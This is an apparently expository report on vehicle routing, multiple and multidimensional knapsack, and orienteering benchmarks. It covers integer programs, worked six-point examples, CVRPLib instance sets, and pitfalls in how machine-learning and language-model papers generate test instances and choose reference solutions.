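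### Two integer programs

Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, give the usual compact program. Its variable x(i,j) is 1 if some vehicle drives directly from i to j, and 0 if none does. Researchers call it the two-index form because the variables do not record which vehicle makes the trip. The program minimises the sum of c(i,j) · x(i,j) under three kinds of constraint:

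- exactly one vehicle arrives at each customer, and exactly one leaves;
- for every group S of customers, vehicles leave the group at least ⌈q(S)/Q⌉ times, where q(S) is the group's total demand and the brackets mean rounding up;
- every variable is 0 or 1.

The constraints on groups are called rounded capacity constraints. The five customers on the map need ⌈5/3⌉ = 2 vehicles, but the 22 km tour leaves that group only once, so the program excludes it. The program also excludes any other overloaded route, because such a route leaves its group of customers once and the constraint requires at least two departures. The same constraints exclude loops that never reach the depot, so the program needs no separate subtour constraints.

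Rounding up makes the relaxation stronger, because the number of vehicles must be whole, so 5/3 rounds up to 2. The bound can still be too low. If three customers each order 6 units and each vehicle holds 10, they need three vehicles, but the bound is ⌈18/10⌉ = 2.

Michel Balinski and Richard Quandt proposed a different program in 1964, the set-partitioning form. It has one variable for each feasible route, equal to 1 if the solution uses the route. For each customer, the variables of all the routes that visit it must add up to 1. The program has no capacity constraints because overloaded routes have no variable. The map has 25 groups of one to three customers, so the program has 25 variables, each weighted by the length of the shortest round trip through its group.

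This form offers a short proof that 26 km is optimal. Give A a price of 2 km and each other customer a price of 6 km, which makes 26 km in all. No feasible route is shorter than the total price of its customers:

| Customers on the route | Total price (km) | Shortest such route (km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| one other | 6 | 8 |
| A and one other | 8 | 12 |
| two others | 12 | 12 |
| A and two others | 14 | 14 |
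| three others | 18 | 19.5 |

Every solution visits each customer once, so its routes together are at least 26 km long. The same argument applies to fractions of routes, so the optimum of the relaxation is also 26 km. On larger instances, the set-partitioning relaxation usually gives a much better bound than the two-index one, but it has too many variables to write down, since 100 customers can form about 17 trillion groups of ten.

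### What optimal routes look like

On a map, the routes of a good solution fan out from the depot like petals. Each route is the shortest round trip through its customers and the depot, so with straight-line distances it never crosses itself. Two different routes can cross, because removing the crossing means exchanging the ends of the routes, which may overload a vehicle.

When vehicles hold few customers, much of the distance is travel between the depot and the places they serve. A simple bound shows how much. A route that visits customer i is at least 2 · d(i) long, where d(i) is the distance from the depot to i. Each customer on the route uses a share q(i)/Q of the vehicle, and these shares add up to at most 1, so the route is at least as long as the sum of 2 · d(i) · q(i)/Q over its customers. Adding this up over all routes gives

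total length ≥ (2/Q) × the sum of q(i) · d(i) over all customers.

On the six-point map this bound is only 14 km, and the best single tour gives a better one, 22 km. The distance bound matters more when there are many routes.

Each additional route adds another trip out and back, so vehicles run nearly full when capacity is tight. However, the shortest solution does not always use the fewest vehicles. Suppose that the vehicles on the map hold 10 units and the orders are 1 for A, 6 for B, 5 each for C and E, and 3 for F. Two vehicles can carry all the orders only if one serves A, B and F and the other serves C and E. Both vehicles then have to serve both sides of the map, and their routes total 35.5 km. Three vehicles driving D-A-B-D, D-C-D and D-E-F-D travel 32 km in total. A test that scores distance should therefore not require the fewest vehicles unless the problem statement does.

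### Hybrid genetic search

Hybrid genetic search (HGS) is a heuristic that Thibaut Vidal, Teodor Gabriel Crainic and colleagues published in 2012. Vidal later released an open-source version for the capacitated problem, and many machine-learning papers use it as their reference solver. It keeps a population of solutions, some of them with overloaded vehicles, and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks two solutions, favouring good ones, and writes each as a single sequence of customers without the depot.
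2. It copies a stretch of one sequence into a new one and adds the remaining customers in the order in which they appear in the other.
3. It cuts the new sequence into routes at the best possible places, which dynamic programming finds quickly.
4. It improves the routes by local search, moving and exchanging customers within and between them. Overloads are allowed at this point, but each excess unit adds a penalty to the length.
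5. It adds the result to the population. When the population gets too large, it removes duplicates and weak solutions, and it gives some credit to solutions that differ from the rest.

The six-point map shows why the cutting step is useful. The best single tour visits the customers in the order C-B-A-E-F. Cutting this sequence after A gives one of the two optimal solutions, and cutting it after B gives the other. The penalties in step 4 let the search pass through overloaded solutions on its way to better ones. For example, exchanging one large order for two small ones may take two moves, the first of which may overload a vehicle.

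How well HGS works depends on the size of the instance. The organisers of CVRPLib, the standard online library for this problem, ran it alongside seven other programs on three test sets named XML, X and XL. Their results, in *The XL Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2026), include these average gaps for HGS and for AILS-II, which the organisers found best on large instances:

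| Test set | Customers | Time per run | HGS | AILS-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML | 100 | 1 minute | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| X, smaller half | 100 to 330 | 10 minutes | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| X, larger half | 330 to 1,000 | 10 minutes | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| XL | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2 hours | 1.36% | 0.07% |

AILS-II concentrates on one solution. It repeatedly removes some customers, puts them back, and then improves the result by local search. Language-model systems such as VRPAgent write code for steps of this kind. The last row somewhat favours AILS-II, because the reference solutions for the XL set were the best ones from the same experiment, and AILS-II had found 93 of the 100. The organisers also ran HGS with its default settings, although this version is meant for at most 1,000 customers, according to its documentation.

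HGS is therefore a very strong reference for instances with a few hundred customers but a weak one for instances with thousands. Feng and colleagues call it the leading human-designed solver for their tests, which include ten instances with 3,000 to 30,000 customers. A program that beats HGS on those instances may not beat the best available heuristic.

### Branch-cut-and-price

The strongest exact solvers use the set-partitioning form but create its variables only as needed. On the six-point map, such a solver could begin with the five single-customer trips, which total 42 km. The relaxation assigns each customer a price, initially the length of its own trip: 6 km for A, 10 km for B and E, and 8 km for C and F. The solver then looks for a feasible route that is shorter than the total price of its customers. D-C-B-A-D is 14 km long and its customers' prices add up to 24 km, so the solver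 adds it, and the total falls to 32 km. E and F still have a combined price of 18 km, but D-E-F-D is only 12 km long, so adding it brings the total down to 26 km. When no such route remains, as with the prices in the earlier proof, the relaxation is solved and the solver can ignore the routes it never created.

Finding such a route is called pricing, which is also NP-hard and closely related to orienteering. Solvers make it easier by allowing some routes that visit a customer twice. This weakens the bound slightly but makes the search much faster.

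The relaxation's solution can still contain fractions of routes. Suppose a vehicle can serve any two of three customers but not all three. The relaxation can then use half of each of the three two-customer routes, which serves everybody with one and a half vehicles, while a real solution needs two. The solver can exclude this fractional solution with a cut that allows at most one chosen route to visit two or more of the three customers. It also adds rounded capacity constraints as cuts. If fractions remain, it branches, as Concorde does.

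CVRPLib's organisers report that all 10,000 XML instances, with 100 customers each, have proven optima. According to CVRPLib's *XML100 Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, VRPSolver, a general branch-cut-and-price program, found most of them, starting from good solutions from HGS. Eighteen instances required a newer way of branching on clusters of customers, and researchers solved another seventeen with branch-and-cut, which applies cuts to the two-index program. Branch-and-cut is most useful when vehicles visit many customers, because long routes make pricing slow.

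As with Concorde, size alone does not predict how long a proof will take. VRPSolver proved the optimum for an X instance with 855 customers in March 2021, according to CVRPLib. The instance X-n313-k71 has only 312 customers, but its optimum was not proved until June 2025, when Zhengzhong You and Yu Yang did so with *RouteOpt*, an open-source exact solver. They settled two other open instances with it at the same time.

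### What makes an instance difficult

CVRPLib's organisers built the XML set with a group of instances for each of the 378 combinations of three depot positions, three customer layouts, seven demand patterns and six route sizes, so the effect of each attribute can be measured separately. The table gives average gaps after one minute for HGS, Helsgaun's LKH-3 (a version of his travelling salesman program that handles vehicle routing) and Google's general-purpose package OR-Tools.

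| Attribute | HGS | LKH-3 | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot in the centre | 0.001% | 0.55% | 1.10% |
| Depot in a corner | 0.006% | 0.38% | 1.77% |
| All demands equal | 0.000% | 0.09% | 0.94% |
| Demands from 1 to 100 | 0.006% | 0.65% | 1.67% |
| Very short routes | 0.006% | 1.29% | 1.64% |
| Ultra-long routes | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.54% |

Instances are easier for all three programs when all customers have equal demands. Local search can then swap any two customers without overloading a vehicle, so it has more moves available. When demands range from 1 to 100, many swaps break the capacity limit, and packing demands into vehicles matters more.

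A corner depot is harder than a central one for HGS and OR-Tools. One likely reason is that the routes all leave in a similar direction and run alongside one another, so there are many plausible ways to divide the customers between them. For LKH-3, a central depot is harder.

Instances with ultra-long routes are close to the travelling salesman problem, and LKH-3 does very well on them. It does worst on instances with very short routes, which require many vehicles. LKH-3 needs the number of vehicles in advance, and in their XL experiment the organisers gave it the smallest possible number, calculated by solving a bin packing problem. On 10 of the 100 instances, none of its 60 runs found a feasible solution. The other programs could use more vehicles.

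Route length has largely the opposite effect on exact solvers based on pricing, for which instances with short routes are easier. Good solutions to an instance can therefore be hard to find even when optimality is comparatively easy to prove, so a benchmark paper that calls its instances hard should specify for which method.

### CVRPLib's test sets and the instances still open

The oldest instances on CVRPLib come from the first decades of research on the problem. By the mid-2010s, exact solvers had solved all the main ones, and good heuristics found the best known solutions to nearly all of them. As on TSPLIB, scores depend on whether distances are rounded. Papers on heuristics usually keep exact distances, while papers on exact methods usually round them. One instance with 50 customers has an optimum of 524.61 with exact distances and 521 with rounded ones.

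Eduardo Uchoa and colleagues published the X set in 2017 to replace the old instances. Its 100 instances have 100 to 1,000 customers and vary in depot and customer locations, demands and route sizes. The names give the size, so X-n766-k71 has 766 points, including the depot, and needs at least 71 vehicles, though solutions may use more. The XL set, released in January 2026, follows the same design and has 100 instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. CVRPLib also hosts ten instances based on Belgian regions, with up to 30,000 customers.

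At the start of 2026, 61 of the 100 X instances had a proven optimum and 39 were open. CVRPLib's organisers thought that most of the best known solutions to those 39 were probably optimal, because nobody had improved one since June 2021. On 22 November 2026, Yuchen Shi of Tongji University improved the solution to X-n766-k71 twice, first to 114,414 and then to 114,413, according to CVRPLib's *Updates*. A better solution to an instance of this size changes a reported gap by a few thousandths of a per cent at most, so the X reference solutions are still reliable enough for scoring language models.

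The XL references are less settled because no exact method can handle these instances yet, so they are best known solutions. Before releasing the set, the organisers ran eight programs for five processor-days each on every instance, then gave other teams 30 days to improve on the results. The teams submitted 1,932 improvements, covering all but one instance, and the largest shortened a solution by 0.419%. The winning team, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, used about 117 processor-years and had a language model rewrite parts of AILS-II. At the end, it held the best solution to 51 instances. A researcher working alone held 4, using about 239 processor-hours.

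The best known solutions have continued to improve. The best solution to XL-n8389-k2028 measured 3,358,731 before the contest and 3,352,570 on 20 November 2026. A program that matched the earlier solution would have had a gap of zero then but would have a gap of 0.18% now. For Flanders2, the largest Belgian instance, the reference fell by about 0.2% between December 2023 and November 2026. Anyone comparing XL or Belgian results from two papers should check which references each paper used.

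### The random instances in machine-learning papers

Most papers on neural networks and language models generate their own test instances. Customers are usually random points in a unit square, each ordering between 1 and 9 units, and a vehicle holds 50. Many papers use 50 or 100 customers, though some lower the capacity to 40 for 50 customers. With a capacity of 50, a solution for 100 customers, who order 500 units on average, typically has 10 or 11 routes with about ten customers each. A solution for 50 customers usually has five or six routes.

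If the depot is also a random point, the best solutions for 100 customers average about 15.6, twice the length of the best travelling salesman tour through 100 points. The average distance from the depot to a customer is 0.52, so the earlier distance bound is 2 × 500 × 0.52 / 50, or about 10.4. Two thirds of the optimal length is therefore unavoidable travel to and from the depot. Some papers put the depot in the middle of the square, which lowers the average distance to 0.38 and the bound to about 7.7. Lengths from two papers are comparable only if both placed the depot in the same way.

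These instances cover a narrow part of what the X and XML sets contain. The random recipe roughly matches one of the 378 combinations in the XML scheme, with scattered customers, small orders and medium routes. It has no clusters of customers, very large orders or routes with more than a couple of dozen stops. CVRPLib offers its generator for training and recommends the fixed XML instances for testing, partly because their proven optima allow gaps to be calculated exactly. Feng and colleagues also object that self-generated test instances change with the random seed and even with the Python version, so two papers that describe the same recipe may have tested on different instances.

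Random instances also come without reference solutions, and the choice of reference can determine how good a method looks. Xiu and colleagues used PyVRP, an open-source package built on HGS, as their reference for random instances with 20 to 500 customers. On 100 customers, the gap was 9.55% for OR-Tools in its automatic mode and 0.45% for POMO, a neural network for routing. If the OR-Tools solutions had been the reference, POMO's gap would have been about −8%, and it would have appeared to beat an established solver. OR-Tools can do much better with guided local search, which Google recommends for better solutions and which gave an average gap of 1.45% on the XML instances after one minute.

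## The multiple knapsack problem, and the different problem that shares its name

In the original multiple knapsack problem, there are several bags, each with its own weight limit, as for the family with three suitcases. Most researchers who test language models on "multiple knapsack" use the name for a different problem, in which one bag has several limits. An air passenger has this problem if the airline restricts both the weight and the volume of her only suitcase.

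The abbreviation MKP can stand for either problem. This report calls the problem with several bags the assignment knapsack, because the solver has to assign items to bags, and the problem with several limits the multidimensional knapsack. With one bag and one limit, both reduce to the hiker's rucksack.

### The two integer programs

In both programs, v(i) is the value of item i.

| | Assignment knapsack | Multidimensional knapsack |
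|---|---|---|
| Variables | x(i,j) = 1 if item i goes into bag j | x(i) = 1 if item i goes into the bag |
| Maximise | the sum of v(i) · x(i,j) over all items and bags | the sum of v(i) · x(i) over all items |
| Capacity | for each bag j, the sum of w(i) · x(i,j) is at most C(j) | for each limit j, the sum of w(i,j) · x(i) is at most C(j) |
| Further constraint | for each item i, the sum of x(i,j) over all bags is at most 1 | none |
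| Weights | one per item | one per item and limit |

With 100 items, the assignment knapsack with five bags has 500 variables, and the multidimensional knapsack with five limits has 100. An answer to the assignment knapsack must give a bag for each packed item, while an answer to the multidimensional knapsack only needs to list the packed items.

Increasing m, the number of bags or limits, also has opposite effects in the two problems. Adding a bag never lowers the optimum, because the family can leave the new bag empty, while adding a limit never raises it, because every packing that satisfies six limits also satisfies the first five.

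### Five items in two bags

The same five items can serve for both problems. Only the multidimensional knapsack uses their volumes.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg | Volume (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 4 | 9 | 2.25 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose two bags hold 5 kg each. A greedy heuristic takes the items in order of value per kilo and puts each into the first bag with room. It puts e into one bag and a into the other. Item b then fits in neither bag, c fills the second bag, and d is left out. The total value is 9 + 6 + 4 = 19.

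The optimum is 20, with a and c in one bag and b and d in the other. This fills both bags exactly and leaves out the item with the highest value per kilo.

Pooling the capacities gives an upper bound, because a single 10 kg bag can hold anything that two 5 kg bags can. Every item is worth 2 per kilo, except e, whose total value is 1 higher than that rate gives, so the pooled bag can hold a value of at most 2 × 10 + 1 = 21. Items e, a and b reach this value, but they don't fit into two 5 kg bags.

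No packing can be worth more than 20. If e is in a bag, the last kilo of that bag stays empty, since every other item weighs at least 2 kg. The other bag holds at most 5 kg of items worth at most 2 per kilo, so the total is at most 19. If e is left out, the two bags hold at most 10 kg of the other items, worth at most 20.

### The same items in one bag with two limits

Now suppose there is one bag that holds 5 kg and 5 litres. Item e leaves only 1 kg of room, so it must be packed alone, for a value of 9. Without e, the total value is twice the total weight, so it can't exceed 10. Reaching 10 takes exactly 5 kg, which means one 3 kg item and one 2 kg item. Of the four such pairs, only b and d fit, at 5 litres. The others take up 8 litres (a and c), 7 litres (a and d) and 6 litres (b and c). The optimum is therefore b and d, worth 10.

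A common heuristic for this problem ranks each item by its value divided by the sum of its weights, here kilos plus litres. Item e scores 9/5 = 1.8, and b is next with 6/5 = 1.2. Once the heuristic packs e, nothing else fits, so it stops at a value of 9, which is 10% below the optimum.

The best answer to one problem can be infeasible or far from optimal for the other. The best packing for two bags weighs 10 kg and takes up 13 litres, so it breaks both limits of the single bag. The best packing for the single bag is feasible in the two-bag problem, but it leaves one bag empty and has an optimality gap of 50%.

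### What optimal packings look like

When the hiker could pack fractions of items, she filled her rucksack in order of value per kilo, or density. The density of the last item she took is a threshold. She packed denser items whole, left out less dense ones, and cut at most one item. An optimal packing of whole items usually differs only in a few items near the threshold, which the solver swaps to use up the remaining space. In 1980 Egon Balas and Eitan Zemel built an algorithm on this idea. It first solves a small core of undecided items and then checks whether the remaining choices were right.

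For random items, a short calculation gives the threshold. Suppose that n items have weights and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the bag holds W. All the items together weigh about n/2. For a threshold t of at most 1, the items below it weigh about n · t/3 and are worth about n · t²/6. Filling the bag therefore requires

t = 1.5 − 3W/n,

and the packed value is about n · (1/2 − t²/6).

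With 100 items and a capacity of 25, the threshold is 0.75 and the value is about 40.6. *PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) reports an average optimum of 40.25 on 250 such instances. Only about 4% of items have a density within 5% of the threshold, so the choice is clear for most items. A hand-written greedy rule had a gap of 0.12% on these instances, and 0.28% on instances with 50 items and half the capacity.

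The relaxation of the assignment knapsack can divide an item among several bags, so it has the same optimum as the relaxation for one pooled bag. In the five-item example, it puts e and a third of a in one bag, and b and the rest of a in the other, for a value of 21. With m bags, the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, returns a solution that divides or only partly packs at most m items.

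If each bag holds dozens of items, a solver can usually rearrange whole items until the bags are almost full. Even ten small items have 1,024 combinations, and one of them will probably fill a given space closely. The optimum is then at or just below the pooled bound. If each bag holds only two or three items, leftover spaces like the kilo next to e are hard to avoid.

The multidimensional knapsack needs a price for each limit, which comes from solving the relaxation. An item goes in if its value exceeds the total price of the capacity it uses. The density of an item is therefore its value divided by the price of its weights, and the threshold is 1. In the example, a kilo has a price of 2 and a litre a price of 0, because the relaxation packs e and a third of b, which take up less than 2 litres. Any limit that the relaxation does not exhaust has a price of zero, and a good packing may leave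 a lot of room under it. With m limits, at most m items are fractional, so with five limits at least 95 of 100 items are whole.

Ranking items by value over summed weight treats every limit as equally important. This works well when all limits are about equally tight, but badly when the sum includes weights under a limit that hardly matters.

### Approximation guarantees

When weights are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves the single knapsack problem by computing the best value for every capacity from zero to the actual one. For five items and a 10 kg bag, this takes about 50 steps. Each additional limit multiplies the size of the table, so five limits of 1,000 units each would need about 10^15 entries.

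For one bag with one limit, an algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in both the number of items and the precision. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for the assignment knapsack with two bags or for the multidimensional knapsack with two limits. The proof for two bags uses n items, each worth 1, whose total weight equals the combined capacity of two equal bags. The optimum is n if the items split into two halves of equal weight, and at most n − 1 otherwise. Such an algorithm could reach an error below 1/n in polynomial time and so decide whether the split exists, which is NP-hard.

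A weaker guarantee allows a running time that is polynomial for each fixed precision but grows very quickly as the precision increases. Chandra Chekuri and Sanjeev Khanna proved it in 2000 for the assignment knapsack with any number of bags. Alan Frieze and Michael Clarke had proved it in 1984 for the multidimensional knapsack with a fixed number of limits, m. Frieze and Clarke's method tries every group of up to k items as the most valuable part of the packing, solves the relaxation for the less valuable items, and drops the fractional ones. At most m items are fractional, and each is worth at most 1/k of the optimum, so the loss is at most m/k. With five limits and a permitted loss of 1%, k is 500, which makes the method impractical.

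When m can grow with the number of items, the assignment knapsack keeps its guarantee but the multidimensional knapsack does not. Each limit in the multidimensional knapsack can forbid one pair of items from being packed together, so the task can become finding the largest group without a forbidden pair. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the optimum for that task.

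### Exact methods and the instances that are still hard

Silvano Martello and Paolo Toth published the classic exact algorithm for the assignment knapsack in 1981. The algorithm finds a good packing by filling the first bag as well as possible, then the second with what is left, and so on. On the five items, it can put a and c into the first bag and b and d into the second, for a total value of 20. It gets an upper bound from the pooled bag, here 21, and branches on which item goes into which bag until the value of the best packing equals the bound.

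David Pisinger improved on this method in 1999. His algorithm solves the pooled problem and then tries to divide the chosen items among the bags. It also reduces capacities that no combination of items can use up. If e is in a 5 kg bag, for example, nothing can fill the last kilo, so the algorithm can treat the bag's capacity as 4 kg. The pool shrinks to 9 kg and the bound for this case falls to 9 + 2 × 5 = 19. The algorithm can then discard the case because it has already found a packing worth 20. Pisinger reported solving instances with 100,000 items in less than a second.

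The assignment knapsack is easier with many items, because there are many ways to fill each bag. The hard instances have many bags and only a few items for each, so the pooled bound is too high and the solver has to search many nearly equivalent ways of dividing the items.

Paul Chu and John Beasley published the standard test set for the multidimensional knapsack in 1998. It has 270 instances with 100, 250 or 500 items and 5, 10 or 30 limits. Each capacity is a quarter, a half or three quarters of the total weight under its limit. The fraction is the same for every limit in an instance, so all the limits are tight at once. An item's value is its average weight across the limits plus a random amount. Heavy items therefore tend to be valuable, densities lie close together, and more items are undecided than in instances with independent values.

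In 2010 Sylvain Boussier and colleagues found the optimum for every instance with 500 items and 10 limits, and for some with 250 items and 30 limits. The instances with 500 items and 30 limits have gone longest without proven optima, and researchers usually score results on them against the best known values. Gaps on these instances are small because the relaxation gives a close bound. As with the travelling salesman problem, most of the difficulty is in proving optimality.

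### How the name changed meaning

The confusion in research on language models goes back to tests for ant colony optimisation, a search that builds many solutions semi-randomly and reinforces the parts that good ones share. *DeepACO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to guide this search on eight problems. Its appendix defines "multiple knapsack" as a problem "also known as m-dimensional Knapsack Problem" and formulates it with one variable per item and m limits.

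A year later, *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, had a language model write the guiding rule as code. Its appendix describes the problem as distributing items among multiple knapsacks, which is the assignment knapsack. However, its instances come from DeepACO, and its prompt asks for a subset of items under "multi-dimensional maximum weight constraints". The function that the model writes receives m weights for each item and returns one score per item, with no reference to a choice of bag.

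Gungordu and colleagues follow ReEvo's settings for generating instances but give the assignment program, citing Pisinger's 1999 paper for it. Their program differs from Pisinger's because an item's weight depends on which bag it goes into, which makes the problem harder to approximate. Chekuri and Khanna showed that when weights can vary between bags, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation better than a certain constant factor unless P = NP. But the rule the language model writes in PathWise takes a "multi-dimensional weight matrix" and returns one score per item, as in ReEvo.

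Other papers use the same name but are clearer about the problem. *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "multiple knapsack" in its main text but gives the multidimensional program in its appendix. Its simulated ants add one item at a time and skip any that would exceed one of the limits. *RoCo* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2025) lists "multiple knapsack" as a subset selection problem, which fits the multidimensional version better.

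### How to tell which problem a paper scored

ReEvo and PathWise show that a paper's definition doesn't reliably indicate which of the two problems it uses. The inputs and outputs are better evidence. In the assignment knapsack, each item has one weight, and a solution records a bag for each packed item. In the multidimensional knapsack, each item has a weight in each dimension, and a solution is a list of items. The scoring function in released code also differs. For the assignment knapsack, it adds up the weights in each bag separately and checks that no item appears twice. For the multidimensional knapsack, it adds up the weights of all the selected items in each dimension.

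The size of the scores can also settle the question, if the paper explains how it generates instances. DeepACO's generator, which ReEvo and PathWise also use, works as follows:

1. It draws the value of each item and all of its m weights at random between 0 and 1.
2. For each limit, it draws a capacity at random between the largest single weight and the sum of all the weights under that limit.
3. In ReEvo and PathWise, each weight is then divided by the capacity of its limit, so that every capacity becomes 1.

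With 100 items, the values add up to about 50, and each capacity is between 1 and 50 before the division. If the five capacities belonged to separate bags, their total would average about 127, while the items together weigh about 50. Only about one instance in 200 would have bags too small to hold all the items, so the optimum would nearly always be close to 50.

Gungordu and colleagues report average values between 21.3 and 22.1 for all the methods they tested on such instances. These scores make sense only for the multidimensional knapsack. The tightest of the five limits has an average capacity of about 9. If it were the only limit, the average optimum would be about 23, by a calculation like the one for the single knapsack. The other limits lower it somewhat. Under the assignment program as printed, the optimum would be near 50, and every method would appear to have a gap of more than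 50%.

### What the generator means for comparisons

The generator produces easier instances than Chu and Beasley's. Its values are independent of the weights, so densities are spread widely, and its limits differ greatly in tightness. By a rough estimate, in about two out of five instances with 100 items, the best packing under the tightest limit also satisfies the other four, so the instance is effectively a single knapsack. On the rest, dividing the weights by the capacities helps simple rules. It makes weights under tight limits larger, so a rule that divides value by summed weight gives those limits more influence without solving the relaxation.

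The random capacities also make the optimum vary a great deal between instances. For 100 items, the standard deviation is about 9, so the average over five instances has a standard error of about 4, and the average over 100 instances has one of about 0.9. Three papers that tested the DeepACO network on instances with 100 items and similar recipes report quite different averages for it:

| Paper | Test instances | Average value for DeepACO | Reference for gaps |
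|---|---|---|---|
| Gungordu and colleagues | 100 | 21.65 | best method in the comparison |
| Xu and colleagues | 64 | 21.96 | none |
| Lv and colleagues | 5 | 16.97 | solutions from OR-Tools |

The last average is lower mainly because the five instances were tighter, as their reference value of 17.16 shows. A score of 20 would be impossible on those instances, but it would be the worst in the comparison on the 100 instances in PathWise.

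Gaps avoid this problem only if they are measured against the same kind of reference. Lv and colleagues measure theirs against solutions from OR-Tools. PathWise uses whichever method did best on the test set, so that method automatically has a gap of 0.00%, and the DeepACO network's 1.82% is only its distance from that method. An exact solver can usually find the true optimum for problems with 100 items and five limits, and using that as the reference would remove the ambiguity.

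## The orienteering problem: the most prize within a limited distance

In orienteering, runners use a map and compass to find marked points called controls. Most races fix the order of the controls, and the fastest runner wins. In another form, each control has a score, and runners choose which controls to visit within a shared time limit. Tsiligirides (1984), in *Heuristic Methods Applied to Orienteering*, published two approximate algorithms for making that choice. Golden, Levy and Vohra (1987), in *The orienteering problem*, defined the problem much as researchers do today. Given a set of places with scores, the task is to find the route from a fixed start to a fixed end that has the highest total score within a time limit. Researchers now often call the scores prizes.

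The orienteering problem combines the knapsack problem with the travelling salesman problem, which makes it harder to check whether a selection fits. A hiker packing a knapsack only has to add up the weights of the items, but a tourist who has picked ten sights can't tell whether they fit into her day until she knows a short enough round trip through them.

### The integer program

Kobeaga, Merino and Lozano (2020), in *A revisited branch-and-cut algorithm for large-scale orienteering problems*, use a program with two kinds of variable. For each place v, y(v) is 1 if the route visits it and 0 if not. For each pair of places, x(i,j) is 1 if the route uses the edge between them. With p(v) for the prize at v, c(i,j) for distances, D for the depot and L for the limit, the program is to maximise the sum of p(v) · y(v) under these constraints:

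- the sum of c(i,j) · x(i,j) over all edges is at most L;
- y(D) = 1;
- at every place v, the variables of its edges add up to 2 · y(v);
- x(i,j) is at most y(i) and at most y(j);
- for every group S with at least three places inside and three outside, and for every place i inside and j outside, the variables of the edges that cross the boundary of S add up to at least 2 · y(i) + 2 · y(j) − 2;
- every x(i,j) is 0 or 1.

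The third constraint gives a visited place two edges and a skipped place none. The constraint on groups replaces the subtour constraints of the travelling salesman problem. If the route visits both i and j, the right-hand side is 2, so at least two edges must cross the boundary. If it skips either of them, the right-hand side is 0 or less and the constraint has no effect, since the route may stay on one side. Without these constraints, a solver could collect the prizes of a distant village by drawing a closed loop there, without counting the distance to and from the village.

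With six places, the program has 15 edge variables and 6 visit variables. It can use each edge only once, so it can't represent a trip to one place and straight back. Every route therefore has at least two stops.

### Six places and a limit of 14 km

The six-point map from the earlier sections can serve again, with D as the depot and a limit of 14 km.

| Place | Prize | Round trip from D (km) | Prize per km |
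|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| F | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

A greedy heuristic extends the route to whichever place offers the most prize per extra kilometre, as long as enough distance is left to return. It goes to F first. B and C are then out of reach, because visiting either after F makes the round trip at least 16 km. A and E would each add 4 km, and A has the larger prize, so the route becomes D-F-A-D, at 12 km. Going on from A to any other place would make it 18 km, so the heuristic stops with a prize of 7.

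The optimum is 9, from the route D-C-B-A-D, which is exactly 14 km long and skips F, the place with the largest prize. The greedy route therefore has a gap of 2/9, or 22.2%. A slightly better heuristic, which can insert a place anywhere in the route, would put E between F and A. This adds only 2 km, raises the prize to 8 and reduces the gap to 11.1%. Reaching 9 requires leaving out F, which neither heuristic does.

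The proof that 9 is optimal has two cases. A route through F can't also visit B or C within 14 km, so it collects at most 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. A route that avoids F can't visit both C and E, because any route that does is at least 17.5 km long. The four places other than F are worth 10 together, so leaving out C or E limits the total to 9.

Raising the limit does not simply add places to the best route. These are the limits at which the optimum changes:

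| Limit (km) | Best prize | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | A |
| 8 | 5 | F |
| 12 | 7 | A and F, or B and C |
| 14 | 9 | A, B, C |
| 18 | 11 | A, B, F |
| about 19.5 | 12 | B, C, F |
| 20 | 14 | A, B, C, F |
| 22 | 15 | all |

F is the best choice with a limit of 8 km, is left out of the best route at 14 km, and is included again at 18 km. A solver therefore can't find the best route for a longer limit just by extending the best route for a shorter one.

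At 22 km the route can collect every prize, since that is the length of the shortest tour. Deciding whether a route can collect every prize within a given limit is the same as deciding whether a tour of at most that length exists, which is the travelling salesman question, so orienteering is also NP-hard. Small instances are just as easy as they are for the travelling salesman problem. A program can use Held and Karp's table to find the shortest round trip through each group of places, then pick the group with the largest total prize whose trip is within the limit.

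### Where the route has to end

Golden and colleagues gave the route separate start and end points, as does *The orienteering problem*, a survey by Vansteenwegen, Souffriau and Van Oudheusden (2011). The route returns to its starting point in *An Optimal Algorithm for the Orienteering Tour Problem* and in *Solving the orienteering problem through branch-and-cut* (Fischetti, Salazar González and Toth, 1998). Machine learning tests nearly always use this round-trip version, with the depot as the start and end.

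A solver for round trips can also handle separate end points if the edge from the end back to the start has length zero and the route has to use it. Dropping the return makes a much bigger difference. On the six-point map, a runner who may stop anywhere can go D-F-A-B in 13 km and collect a prize of 11. If an evaluator forgot to add the 5 km back to the depot, this answer would have a gap of −22.2%, although the full trip is 18 km.

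Races in real terrain also break the assumption that a leg always uses up the same amount of the limit. *An Exact Branch-and-Cut Method for the Asymmetric Orienteering Problem ...* (2026) calculates this amount from race maps, elevation data and a model of the energy runners use. It depends on the leg's direction, because of slopes, and on how hard the runner has already worked. With fatigue, the total for a route is no longer a sum of fixed edge lengths, so the program above doesn't cover it.

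### What optimal routes look like

The shortest tour through an optimal selection of places is always an optimal route, because shortening a route through the same places leaves the prize unchanged. An optimal route can also include a detour, provided it stays within the limit. With a limit of 24 km, the 24 km tour of the six-point map is as good as the 22 km one, so a scorer should compare prizes and only check that the length is within the limit.

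With many places, good routes use nearly all of the limit, because another place close to the route usually fits into the remaining distance. A lot can go unused when there are few places. For example, the best route on the six-point map is still the 14 km one when the limit is 17 km.

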